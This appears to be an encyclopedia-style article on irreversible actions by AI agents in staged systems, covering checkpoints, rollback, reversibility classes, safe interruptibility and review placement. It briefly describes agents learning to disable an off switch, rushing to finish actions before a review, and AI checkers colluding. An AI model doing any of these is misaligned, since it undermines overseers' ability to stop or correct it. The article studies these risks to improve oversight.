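# Irreversible actions during the execution stage of AI systems with checkpoints

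## Stages, checkpoints and actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act, such as by running commands, changing files, searching databases or sending messages. Each action is one tool call, and most studies count an agent's work in tool calls. In the simplest arrangement, a person gives the agent a task, the agent plans and does the work, and the person sees the result at the end. In a staged system, one part proposes a plan, another evaluates it, and a third carries it out in the execution stage. People can stop the work between stages.

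Reviewing a plan before execution is attractive because a plan is text that people can easily read, debate and discard, while the actions that follow from it may be difficult or impossible to undo. But a one-page plan can lead to hundreds of actions, and it cannot specify every choice they involve. Choices that the approved plan left open are called sub-decisions, and the agent makes them during the execution stage, usually with nobody looking.

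### The open agency model

Eric Drexler of the University of Oxford described the general form of such a system in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). He argued against a picture that had long dominated discussion of AI risk, in which a single powerful agent has its own goals, makes plans that outsiders may be unable to read, and acts on them. In that picture, people may get only one chance to set the goals correctly.

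Drexler's alternative looks more like an organisation. People give goals as prompts to several generative models, which return a variety of plans, most of which are discarded. Independent critics compare and evaluate the plans to help with the selection. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan through what Drexler calls "incremental actions", within schedules and budgets, while several independent monitoring mechanisms guide revision of the plan. Drexler claims that separate roles, small steps and readable plans make imperfect safety methods more effective and failures less catastrophic, but he does not claim that they make the models trustworthy.

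Drexler qualifies his model in two ways that matter for the execution stage. First, the model describes roles and relationships, and a single very capable AI model could in principle fill any or all of the roles. Dividing the labour therefore does not limit how competent the agent that executes the plan is, or how well it can improvise. Second, he grants that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving a car or playing a board game. He means his model for work like building a factory or developing a drug, where many skills have to fit together over time. But a factory project contains thousands of narrow, fast jobs, and a staged system will presumably give each of them to a single agent. The execution stage can therefore include the kind of agent that Drexler removed from the planning role.

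How much oversight is possible therefore depends on what "incremental" means, and Drexler doesn't specify the size of an increment. If it is one action followed by a look at the result, oversight covers every action, but if it is a whole delegated job, the monitors see the job only once it is over. In his everyday example, travel planning, the bounded task is making the reservations, and a person could plausibly check each one. Checking every action is harder in larger work. In the discussion under Drexler's essay, one reader asked who would oversee every nanomachine in a treatment against ageing, and another replied that people could not check that many instructions, so other AI systems would have to.

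The software engineer David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed a related design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). It separates modelling the world, planning against the model, and acting in real time. A top-level policy delegates small tasks to trained components with short, fixed time horizons. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), give one minute as an example and explain that a component's reward turns negative if it has not stopped by then. People can restart the system if they dislike the outcome, but a restart does not undo what the component has already done. In 2024 davidad added a note that Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funder ARIA, had largely superseded the draft. That programme has since moved further from the original design. In May 2026 it was revised to focus on tools for verifying software and on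 cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

### Two meanings of "checkpoint"

Engineers use "checkpoint" for two different safeguards. One is a review checkpoint, where work waits until a person or another system approves it. The other is a saved state, a stored copy of the agent's or the environment's condition to which a system can return. Anthropic uses the word in both senses. Its programming agent, Claude Code, stores a copy of the user's code before every prompt, and the documentation calls each copy a checkpoint. In Anthropic's guide to building agents, which Willison quotes at length in *Building effective agents* (2024), agents "pause for human feedback at checkpoints".

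A review checkpoint can prevent an action that has not yet happened, while a saved state only allows rollback, meaning a return to the stored condition after something has gone wrong. Rollback restores only what the saved copy covers. In Claude Code, the copy covers edits that the agent makes with its own file-editing tools. Anthropic warns that a rollback does not restore files the agent changed by running shell commands, or undo most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts. Claude Code also stores only one copy per prompt, so an agent that makes 500 tool calls in response to a single prompt leaves one copy, taken before the first call.

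Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, describe the underlying difficulty by dividing an agent's state into two parts. The first is the agent's context, including its instructions, its reasoning and the results it has seen. Because the context is data, a system can always cut it back to an earlier point. The second part is what the agent has changed in the world, and only some of those changes can be undone. If a system rolls back only the context after the agent has sent an email, the recipient still has the email even though the agent's context no longer contains it.

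### Four kinds of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four kinds, based on whether the agent can go back afterwards. They then prove limits on how far an agent can change course once it has acted.

- A read-only action changes nothing outside the agent. Looking up a train time is an everyday case.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse. If *a* is the action and *a*⁻¹ its inverse, then performing *a* and afterwards *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Moving a folder to another shelf is reversible as long as somebody remembers the old place and may put it back.
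- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable at a cost. A traveller who cancels a hotel booking for a fee has compensated for it.
- For an irreversible action no undoing exists, and no compensation that anyone could afford. Shredding the only copy of a letter belongs here.

(Zhai and colleagues call the read-only kind "idempotent". Programmers normally use that word for an action that has the same effect whether one performs it once or ten times, such as switching a setting off, and such an action does change something.)

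*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes an action as reversible only if the earlier state can be restored exactly. This requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the actor already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A log of changes may meet only the first requirement. If only an administrator can restore a record, the action is reversible for the administrator but not for the agent. The paper has a separate class, "hard to recover", for cases that need a human or an outside process. Even an exact restoration can do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file to its earlier state, they removed the agent's mistake but also a paragraph that a colleague had written since.

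How reversible an action is therefore depends on its circumstances, and the tool's name is a poor guide. When Waghmare and Sufi tested closing a browser tab with an unsaved form, the text could be recovered with some combinations of browser, editor and recovery method but not with others. Ratings of the same tool can also differ. The same researchers labelled 536 tools that agents can use, and when one of them re-rated 148, his ratings matched the existing labels for only 75. He rated 67 as harder to undo than their labels indicated. He mostly approved ratings that an AI model had proposed, so neither set of labels can be treated as ground truth. Some of the differences came from assumptions about, for instance, whether outsiders would see the change and who could perform the recovery.

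Many effects can be withdrawn for a limited period, and the commit point is the moment that period ends. For a letter, this is when the envelope drops into the post box. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes a table of actions that AI agents might take in banking, which lists a trade within its cancel window as partially reversible and the settlement of a payment as irreversible.

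Software can pass the commit point before anyone has a chance to check the change. Databases commonly let a user make a change provisionally and then either commit it or cancel it with a command named ROLLBACK. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool through which agents update a small database, and found that it committed each update before returning its answer, so a later ROLLBACK could not cancel the update. The researchers could still repair the record with a second update because they had copied the old value beforehand. An action can therefore sometimes be reversed after the commit point, but only through repair, which depends on what somebody saved earlier.

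### The duplicate-records example

Suppose a firm asks a staged system to remove duplicate customer records from its database. One model proposes a plan to find the records that appear to describe the same customer, merge each group into one, and report the totals. Another model criticises the plan. A person reads it, finds it sensible and approves it. The executing agent then makes 500 tool calls, some to search and compare records and others to merge them. A person then reads the final report.

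Nobody can reverse a merge in HubSpot, a widely used program for managing customer records, according to its help page *Merge records* (2026). Yet nothing in the plan looks dangerous, and merging even sounds more careful than deleting. HubSpot also lets other software merge two contacts with a single request, so one tool call can make a permanent change. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classes "CRM updates", meaning changes to customer records of this sort, as "reversible". That may be right for correcting a telephone number, but a permission based on the whole class would also allow merges.

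The approved plan leaves many decisions to the agent. It has to decide what counts as a duplicate, because two records with the same surname and address may describe one customer or a father and son, and two records with the same office email address may describe two employees. It also has to decide how much similarity is enough, and what to do with a pair that falls just short.

For every pair of records it agrees to merge, the agent must choose which becomes the primary one, and that choice largely determines which data the firm keeps. By default, HubSpot prioritizes the primary record's values and uses the other record only to fill gaps. Salesforce, a competing program, has a stricter rule for merges that developers write in its own programming language. The master record's values always replace the others unless the developer copies a value across first. If the agent picks the older record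 as primary, an outdated delivery address may become the customer's current one.

Merging two HubSpot contacts also triggers software rules that were not in the plan. If one contact has the status "marketing" and the other "non-marketing", the merged contact becomes "marketing". The merged record takes whichever sales stage is further along, so a prospect merged by mistake with a customer is then listed as a customer. The record that does not survive is removed from every fixed list it was on. Both records also leave any automated workflow they were active in, except in accounts that are in a current trial of a new feature. If that workflow was sending reminders about an unpaid invoice, the reminders presumably stop. An agent that knows these rules can work around some of them, but the person who approved the plan had no particular reason to think of them.

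Users can partly repair a merge. HubSpot keeps a list of the records that went into each merged one, and a user can take the second email address out of a merged contact and create a new contact with it. The firm then has two contacts again, but somebody still has to work out which notes, purchases and conversations belonged to whom. For up to 90 days, the program can also export the values that records held before a merge, but only for merges that users made in one tool for managing duplicates.

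The 500 calls therefore differ in how reversible they are. The searches are read-only. Correcting a field is reversible if the agent noted the old value and nobody has acted on the new one. A mistaken merge is at best compensable. An employee might rebuild one customer's record in an afternoon, but the work grows with the number of bad merges and the time before anyone notices. If the merged record has led the firm to send one customer's details to another, rebuilding the record will not undo the disclosure.

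The system in this example has a review checkpoint before the tool calls and another after them. Its checkpoint granularity, the amount of execution between reviews, is 500 calls. The person approved the plan before there was a list of matching pairs, because finding the pairs was part of the work. By the time a person reads the final report, every merge is past its commit point, and a line such as "duplicates merged" will look the same whether the father and the son are still two customers or have become one.

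## Theory: what stopping between stages can and cannot undo

A stop before execution lets people reject a bad plan with little loss. In the duplicate-records example, a reviewer who notices that the plan would match customers by surname and address alone can send it back, and the firm loses only the time spent writing and reading it.

A stop partway through execution can limit how far an error spreads. If the agent has to pause after listing the matching pairs so that a person can check some of them, a bad matching rule will have spoiled only the list, which the agent can produce again, and the customer records will be unharmed. The pause also lets the firm change its instructions, for example by telling the agent to leave closed accounts alone. Zhai and colleagues point out that without a pause, a user who has second thoughts must either wait for a result that may be wrong or interrupt the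 agent and lose its work.

These benefits all concern actions after the stop. The case against relying on stops is that the important choices may come up between them, and the damage may be complete before the next one.

### What approval of a plan leaves open

One reader of Drexler's essay estimated how much people tell a system about what they want by choosing among its plans. A plan for a difficult task contains at least kilobytes of information, and people could not economically read more than, say, four billion plans. Choosing one of four billion conveys about 32 bits, or four bytes, since 2³² is roughly 4.3 billion. The reader thought feedback would convey far more. If people compared the same plans two at a time, each comparison would add a bit, for a total of two billion bits.

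By the same measure, approving or rejecting a single plan conveys at most one bit. People contribute more than this overall, since they also write the original request and can explain a rejection. But the approval itself conveys no more than that, and it accepts whatever the plan leaves open along with everything it specifies.

An agent that fills these gaps well is making plans of its own. Besides choosing a matching rule, the agent in the duplicate-records example has to order the work and decide what to do when a merge fails. Nate Soares, a critic of Drexler's approach, argued that splitting an AI system into specialised services doesn't avoid the problem of making it do what people intend, because either the services are too weak for the job or one of them has enough general intelligence to raise the whole problem again. Drexler replied that his model does not limit how intelligent the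 parts may be, and that he had instead argued that very capable systems would find it hard to collude. That reply addresses collusion between systems, but not a single executing agent that picks a bad method in good faith.

The agent's tools determine how much its planning matters. An agent that can only correct telephone numbers cannot merge anyone's records, however well it plans.

### Action rate and reaction time

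A stop during execution takes time to work. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, decide to intervene and give the order, and the agent goes on acting in the meantime. If it completes *r* actions per second and the whole reaction takes *d* seconds, the number of actions it completes before the stop takes effect is

*N* = *r* × *d*.

An agent that makes one tool call every two seconds makes 150 calls while a person takes five minutes to react. It finishes all 500 calls of the duplicate-records job in under 17 minutes, so a supervisor who checks every half hour may see nothing until the job is over. Ten such agents working in parallel make 1,500 calls in five minutes. Requests already sent to another company's server may still go through after the agent has stopped.

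Halving the agent's speed, *r*, reduces *N* as much as halving the reaction time, *d*. But *N* is a poor measure of damage because it counts all actions equally, even though 150 searches change nothing and one command can delete a database. If a share *q* of the actions is irreversible and spread evenly over the run, the expected number of irreversible actions is *q* × *r* × *d*. An agent that does all its searching first and all its merging last will take far fewer irreversible actions than this if the stop comes early in the run, and far more if it comes late.

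A review checkpoint avoids the delay by making the next action wait for approval, but this also holds up the work that follows. A time limit does not avoid the delay, since the one-minute horizon in the example from davidad's architecture would still allow 30 calls at one call every two seconds, and 600 at ten calls per second.

### Dividing execution into smaller stages

Dividing execution into smaller stages reduces the risk from irreversible actions but never removes it. If 500 unreviewed calls are too many, designers can add a review after every 50, or every five. But the agent still decides how to perform the five merges in a stage, and even a reviewer who approves every call sees its effects only afterwards. Someone who approves one HubSpot merge also approves the automatic changes that come with it, whether or not they know about them.

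There is always some smallest step that runs without a review inside it, so designers have to limit the damage it can do. If each action can cause at most *m* permanent damage, and the damage simply adds up, *n* unreviewed actions can cause at most *n* × *m*. Reviewing more often reduces *n*, while taking away the agent's permission to merge or letting it work only on a copy of the database reduces *m*.

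A sequence of actions can do more damage than the sum of what each action would do alone. Deleting a backup is harmless as long as the original exists, and deleting the original is reversible as long as the backup exists, but an agent that does both has destroyed the data. A limit applied to one action at a time would allow each deletion, so the limit has to cover the whole unreviewed sequence.

Someone also has to do the extra reviews. In the exchange about nanomachines under Drexler's essay, the reader who wanted other AI systems to do the checking suggested that, for each decision, the system consult 10 to 20 other models and make sure that they did not propose a significantly different plan. The reader estimated that this would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. Each model would work in short sessions, and a separate check would confirm that its input resembled its training data. Because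 software would do all of this, the reader expected little delay, even in a self-driving car.

The reader who had raised the problem then admitted to misunderstanding the proposal and thinking that people would make every decision. The two had imagined very different systems from the same diagram, one in which people oversee the actions and one in which people oversee the models that oversee the actions.

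Checking by other models solves the problem of speed, but its reliability depends on whether the models make different mistakes. The proposal's defender argued that rational agents should reach the same answer, so a disagreement would expose an error or a deception. But twenty models that learned from similar text may all mistake two people with the same surname and address for one customer, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. The other reader added that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well, for instance when every part is under pressure to obtain a larger budget. People also do not review the checkers' decisions, so the system still needs a limit on the harm that a wrong decision can cause.

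### Output that cannot roll back

Database engineers faced permanent effects long before AI agents existed. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, separated "protected" actions, which a system must be able to undo, from "real" actions, which nobody can undo. He gave cash dispensers and aeroplane wings as examples of equipment that performs real actions. He also compared a system's log of changes to the thread Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth, which let him retrace his steps but could not undo the killing of the Minotaur.

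*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes how networks of programs recover from crashes. Each program regularly saves its state, and after a crash it resumes from one of these saves. But if program A returns to a point before it sent a message to program B, B holds a message that A has not yet sent, so B must go back too. That may force a third program back, and in the worst case every program returns to its starting point. Engineers call this the domino effect, and they can prevent it by coordinating when the programs save. Agents that pass results to each other could presumably have the same problem if a system saved each agent's state separately.

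A rollback cannot reverse effects outside the system. It cannot unprint a character or recover cash that a machine has handed to a customer. Before releasing any output, a system must therefore ensure that it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem. An agent about to send an email, for example, must first save enough state that a crash cannot leave it with no record of the email and likely to send it again. This delays each output and can slow the rest of the system.

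This solution only covers some of the ways an agent can fail. Elnozahy and colleagues limit their survey to programs that fail by stopping, and exclude programs that keep running but do the wrong thing. An agent that mistakenly merges the records of a father and his son fails in the second way. A system could solve the output commit problem perfectly and still recover, after a power cut, to the state in which the agent decided on that merge. Agents can still use the idea of holding an output back until some condition is met, but the condition has to include a check that the output is right.

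Holding everything back until the end becomes impractical when the work takes a long time. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) observed that long database transactions hold resources and delay shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that either all the parts finish or compensating transactions amend the completed parts. For example, a travel saga might book a flight, then a hotel and then a car. If no car is available, it would cancel the hotel and the flight.

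Other people can see and use the results of the early steps before the saga finishes, so returning to the old state may no longer be possible or even desirable. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* gives compensation the more modest aim of semantically undoing the unwanted transaction while preserving the work of others who have already read its results. Compensation guarantees a consistent state, which need not be the earlier one. This kind of repair would have kept the paragraph that a colleague wrote after the agent's mistake and before the file was restored.

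Compensation also has to work during failures. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues write that many developers can write and test a saga, but few get it right when the server crashes. They want systems to guarantee that the compensating steps run, though this would not help with an action that has no compensating step.

### How reversibility limits revision

Zhai and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents that receive new instructions while working. They write an agent's state at time *t* as a pair (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ), where *E*ₜ is its context and *W*ₜ is what it has changed in the world. The agent cannot recover the time and computing power it has used, and the theory leaves them out of the state.

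Proposition 1, the main result, concerns actions that a new instruction has made unacceptable. If such an action was read-only, it needs no undoing. If it was reversible, the agent must perform the inverse action and incur its cost. If it was compensable, the agent must compensate for it at a cost greater than zero, which no algorithm can avoid once the action has happened. If it was irreversible, the agent can no longer fully satisfy the new instruction.

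As the researchers say, each case follows directly from the definitions of the four classes, so the proposition restates those definitions in terms of cost. It is still useful because it shows where a more intelligent model stops helping, since even a better model cannot recall a delivered email. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change the tools and the order of work, for example by adding ways to cancel and postponing irreversible steps. A better planner could also help by not taking the unacceptable action, although it can hardly foresee every change of mind.

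They also propose a number for comparing tasks, the reversibility ratio:

ρ(*T*) = (read-only and reversible tools) / (all tools available for task *T*).

If nine of an agent's twelve tools are read-only or reversible, ρ is 0.75. According to their Corollary 2, a run of *n* actions then contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions with unavoidable costs. For the 500 calls in the duplicate-records example, this lower bound would be 125.

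The corollary does not follow, because it treats the share of tools as if it were the share of calls. An agent with a single merging tool among twelve may use it 400 times or never, and only a record of its calls can show which. Compensable actions also take no work to revise if the new instruction does not conflict with them. The researchers' benchmark contains a counterexample. Its scenarios begin with eight read-only or reversible steps, and the ninth is the first compensable one. With ρ at 0.25, the corollary predicts that at least 6.75 of the first nine actions take work to revise, but the actual number is one.

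#### Where to roll back to

Restarting an agent from the beginning whenever a new instruction arrives would throw away good work. Zhai and colleagues instead propose earliest-conflict rollback. The system searches the agent's actions in order for the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new instructions. If this is action *i*, the system cuts the agent's context back to step *i* − 1, undoes or compensates whatever it can from *i* onwards, and lets the agent continue. Irreversible actions stay in place, so they need separate treatment.

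They prove that *i* − 1 is the best point to return to, on three assumptions:

- The work up to any point fits the new instructions exactly when all its compensable and irreversible actions do.
- Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Going back further never wastes less work.

The proof is then short. Any later point keeps a conflicting action, and any earlier point costs at least as much. (The paper also claims that no other point is equally good, which would require the costs to rise strictly.)

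The first assumption is the weakest, because a harmless early step can contain the mistake that causes a harmful later one. Suppose the agent writes a bad matching rule into its notes at step 20 and makes the first wrong merge at step 60. Writing the note is reversible, so the system does not examine it and returns the agent to step 59 with the rule still in its context. The agent may well make the same merge again. Zhai and colleagues reply that a model can reason afresh and that a model also judges whether actions conflict. But in their procedure, the model judges this only for compensable and irreversible actions.

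The theorem also compares only repairs that roll back everything after a chosen point. If only the third of 500 merges was wrong, earliest-conflict rollback would also try to compensate the correct merges after it. Repairing the third merge alone could take much less work, as long as no later merge depended on it.

#### The StreamBench experiment

Zhai and colleagues tested their method on StreamBench, a benchmark they built from three office tasks: planning an event, arranging a trip, and writing and publishing a report. In each of 1,008 runs, an agent based on the model DeepSeek-V3 worked on one of the tasks until a new instruction arrived, such as a change from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. A second copy of the model scored the outcome from 1 to 5, based on the agent's account and the simulated emails, bookings and payments. "Wasted" steps are those the agent completed before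 the instruction and then discarded.

| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Wasted steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the instruction from the start | 3.79 | 0.00 | 18.0 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 30.2 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 27.6 |
| Continue without rollback | 2.78 | 0.00 | 28.2 |
| Ignore the instruction | 1.99 | 0.00 | 22.9 |

Full restarts wasted 14.6 times as many steps as earliest-conflict rollback, and the difference in quality between them was small enough to be chance. The experiment's design largely determined the difference in wasted steps. The new instruction always arrived right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so the rollback rarely had more than one step to discard. Rollback also saved much less total work, with runs taking only about 9 percent fewer steps than full restarts.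 They used about 17 percent more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, although that count includes the scoring.

The evidence that rolling back improves the outcome is mixed. Rollback helped most when an instruction imposed a new limit that the agent had already broken, such as a maximum budget. In those cases, the score was 2.72 with rollback and 1.92 without. But continuing without rollback did as well or better at three of the four reversibility-ratio levels. The scores by level are also hard to reconcile with the table above, because the lowest of the four scores without rollback is 2.78, the same as the overall average. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, earliest-conflict rollback scored 2.07, a full restart 2.48, and ignoring the instruction 2.08.

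All the tools were simulated, so no recipient could read an email and act on it before the correction arrived. StreamBench therefore shows that an agent can follow the procedure, but provides little evidence about how well compensation works outside a simulation.

A further set of 8,400 runs, with a scripted stand-in for the model, comes closest to testing the relation between delay and damage. The researchers kept the instruction the same and changed when it arrived. Earliest-conflict rollback discarded no steps if the instruction came before any compensable or irreversible action, an average of 0.49 if it came just after the first such action, 1.28 if it came late and 2.10 if it came after all of them. By that last point, the quality scores of all the methods had converged, so even starting again gained little. The trend is the one expected from Proposition 1, although a script cannot show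 how a real agent would behave.

### Agents that do not resist a stop

Other theory concerns whether an agent will let people stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines this question for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In the paper's example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a small reward or carry boxes in from outside for a larger one. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot may learn from this that going outside brings little reward, and stay inside. A more capable agent could learn to disable its off switch.

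An agent is safely interruptible, in their sense, if interruptions do not permanently distort what it learns. In the long run it chooses actions as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether this holds can depend on a small detail of the learning method. After each action, both of the standard methods they examined update an estimate *Q* of how much reward the action leads to:

- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next.
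- Sarsa uses *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent really takes next, even if a person forced it.

Interruptions therefore affect Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by having it use an action the agent would have chosen itself.

None of this makes the agent's actions reversible. The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa apply only to environments in which an agent can get from any state to any other in finite time, which excludes those where it can destroy the only copy of a file. For environments where unrecoverable mistakes are possible, Orseau and Armstrong instead compare the agent with an ideal one that takes over from the same history. If the agent has already deleted a database, the ideal agent also has to start without it, so the loss does not count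 against the agent. An agent could therefore meet this standard and never resist being stopped, but still do permanent damage before anyone stops it.

An interruption can prevent irreversible harm if it comes in time, and Orseau and Armstrong name this as one of its uses. It can also leave work half done. They allow for this by letting the designers choose what the agent does when interrupted, such as stepping back from a cliff instead of freezing. When the agent knows about a stop in advance, they would also want it to prepare, so that the stop disrupts its current tasks as little as possible. They leave this problem open and suspect that it needs a completely different solution. Agents in staged systems often know about review checkpoints in advance. An agent that expects one could finish a merge it has begun and hold off starting another, but it could also rush to finish the remaining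 merges before the review.

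## Theory: where to place checkpoints and how many to have

Designers can put review checkpoints after the plan, after each sub-task, before every action, or only before actions that pass a commit point. The table applies each option to the duplicate-records job, assuming the job has five sub-tasks and four of its 500 calls make a permanent change.

| Placement | Reviews | Delay and attention | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
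|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per plan | 1 | One pause before work starts | A wrong goal, or a bad method that the plan states | Every sub-decision |
| Once per sub-task | 5 | A pause after each stage, with about 100 calls to look through | A bad list of matching pairs, if the stage ends before merging begins | Permanent changes made within the stage |
| Before every action | 500 | Two to five hours of approvals | Any call that looks wrong by itself | Harm that only several calls together cause, and whatever a tired reviewer lets through |
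| Before commit points | 4 | One to three minutes of approvals | A wrong permanent change | Permanent changes that nobody recognised as such, and harm from reversible ones |

The approval times come from an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, in which 80 volunteers approved or denied actions that an agent proposed. The median decision took 16 seconds when the screen showed only a short description of the action, and 39 seconds when it also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. Approving all 500 calls at these speeds would take about 2.2 to 5.4 hours, for a job that the agent can finish in 17 minutes.

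Reviewing every action may also be less safe than reviewing only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a harmful action is likely to get through. Reviewing after each sub-task requires fewer decisions, but the reviewer has to find mistakes in a long record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who read such records missed small errors with large effects.

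*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the number of reviews as an optimisation problem. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β a measure of how strongly errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If *h* is smaller than *c*, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

*a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5 and *h* at three tenths of *c*, the result is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. But the formula uses one average harm for all actions, and so it gives the number of reviews without saying which actions need them. If a person reviewed a random 22 percent of the 500 calls, they would on average see fewer than one of the four permanent changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead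 recommends choosing the points by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because people cannot approve every action in a long chain.

### How often to save a state

In 1974, J. W. Young published a formula for a related problem: how often a long computation should save its state. Frequent saves take time, but a failure destroys more work when saves are rare. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation of the formula.

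Let *S* be the time one save takes, *F* the average time between failures, *R* the time needed to recover, and *T* the interval between saves. Between two failures the computer makes *F*/*T* saves. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys *T*/2 of work. The time lost per failure is therefore

*L* = (*F*/*T*) × *S* + *T*/2 + *R*.

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to *T* is zero, so −*FS*/*T*² + 1/2 = 0, and

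*T* = √(2 × *S* × *F*).

If a save takes 1 minute and a failure happens every 200 minutes, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 200) = 20 minutes. The saves then take 10 minutes per failure, and each failure destroys 10 minutes of work on average. Saving every 10 minutes or every 40 minutes would raise the total time lost per failure from 20 minutes to 25, so a rough estimate of the failure rate is good enough.

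In 2006, J. T. Daly refined the formula to √(2*S*(*F* + *R*)) − *S*, where *R* is the recovery time. According to *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016), this is an excellent estimate if the interval and one save together take less than half the average time between failures. With a recovery time of 10 minutes, the interval in the example becomes 19.5 minutes.

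Both formulas assume that a failure is detected almost at once. Saxena and colleagues also examine errors that take longer to detect than the interval between saves. If a save takes one second and failures occur hourly, the best interval is normally 1.4 minutes, but it rises to slightly more than two minutes if detection takes two minutes. They also recommend keeping several saved states, since the latest may be unusable. This matters for agents because a wrong merge can go unnoticed for weeks and be present in every copy made since.

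### Spacing reviews when work can be redone

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to reviews by people. They first watched eight people use real agents. When a final result looked wrong, participants usually went through the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

For each possible position of the next review, the researchers' model calculates the expected time from the length of the review, the chance that every step so far is right, and the chance that the first mistake came at any particular step. A mistake adds the time needed to find it and redo the work from there. The model works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time. For a 16-step image-editing task, that schedule has a review after nearly every step if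 each step has a 70 percent chance of being right, but a single review at the end if the chance is 99 percent.

In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's schedule and 265 seconds with one review at the end, a saving of 13.5 percent. The schedule reduced the time by about 29 percent when the agent made an error early and by 2 percent when the error came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late.

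In their model, Zhou and colleagues assume that a review always reveals an existing error, although participants in the preliminary study failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 trials. They also assume that the agent can redo any step. They leave mandatory reviews before high-stakes actions, such as permanently deleting a file, to future work.

### Why these rules do not carry over to irreversible actions

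Young's formula and the model of Zhou and colleagues both measure an error by the time it wastes. Suppose that each failure in Young's formula also causes permanent damage equivalent to *H* lost minutes. The total loss becomes *L* + *H*. Because saving more often does not change *H*, it drops out of the derivative and the best interval is still 20 minutes, whether the damage is a misdirected email or the loss of a firm's only customer database.

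Reviews after the fact have the same limit, because even an immediate review would not undo the first wrong merge. For an agent that is right 99 percent of the time, the only review under the model would come after all the merges.

A check can prevent permanent damage only if it comes before the action. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a theorem that neither review nor the ability to undo harm can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. Prevention here means removing the agent's ability to cause the harm, for example by withholding permission to merge. Requiring a reviewer's approval before each merge can also prevent harm, but only if the reviewer recognises the mistake.

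### The 500 calls, with a check before each permanent change

A simple calculation shows how much such a check could help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts the share of irreversible actions at 0.8 percent, which would be 4 of the 500 calls. Suppose that each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one permanent error is then

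1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%.

If a reviewer catches a share *d* of wrong calls, the chance that a call is wrong and gets through falls to 0.01 × (1 − *d*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that human testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and an automatic check blocked 89 percent. The chance of a permanent error falls only to 3.4 percent at the human testers' rate and to 0.4 percent at the automatic check's rate.

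These results assume that the system recognises all four calls as irreversible and sends them for review. A call that it wrongly treats as reversible goes ahead with its full 1 percent risk:

| Irreversible calls recognised | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 89% | Reviewer catches everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 3.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 3 of 4 | 3.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 3.7% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
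| None | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Failing to recognise one of the four irreversible calls triples the risk that remains with the 89 percent reviewer. Even a perfect reviewer who sees only three of the calls leaves more than twice as much risk as the 89 percent reviewer who sees all four. So with a good reviewer, recognising the last irreversible call reduces risk more than any further improvement in the reviewing.

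The calculation is only an illustration, because its inputs come from different settings and the 1 percent error rate is an assumption. The 0.8 percent share describes agents' work in general, while a job merging records would contain many more permanent changes. With 100 merges, the chance of at least one permanent error is 63 percent without review, 58 percent with the weaker reviewer and 10 percent with the stronger one.

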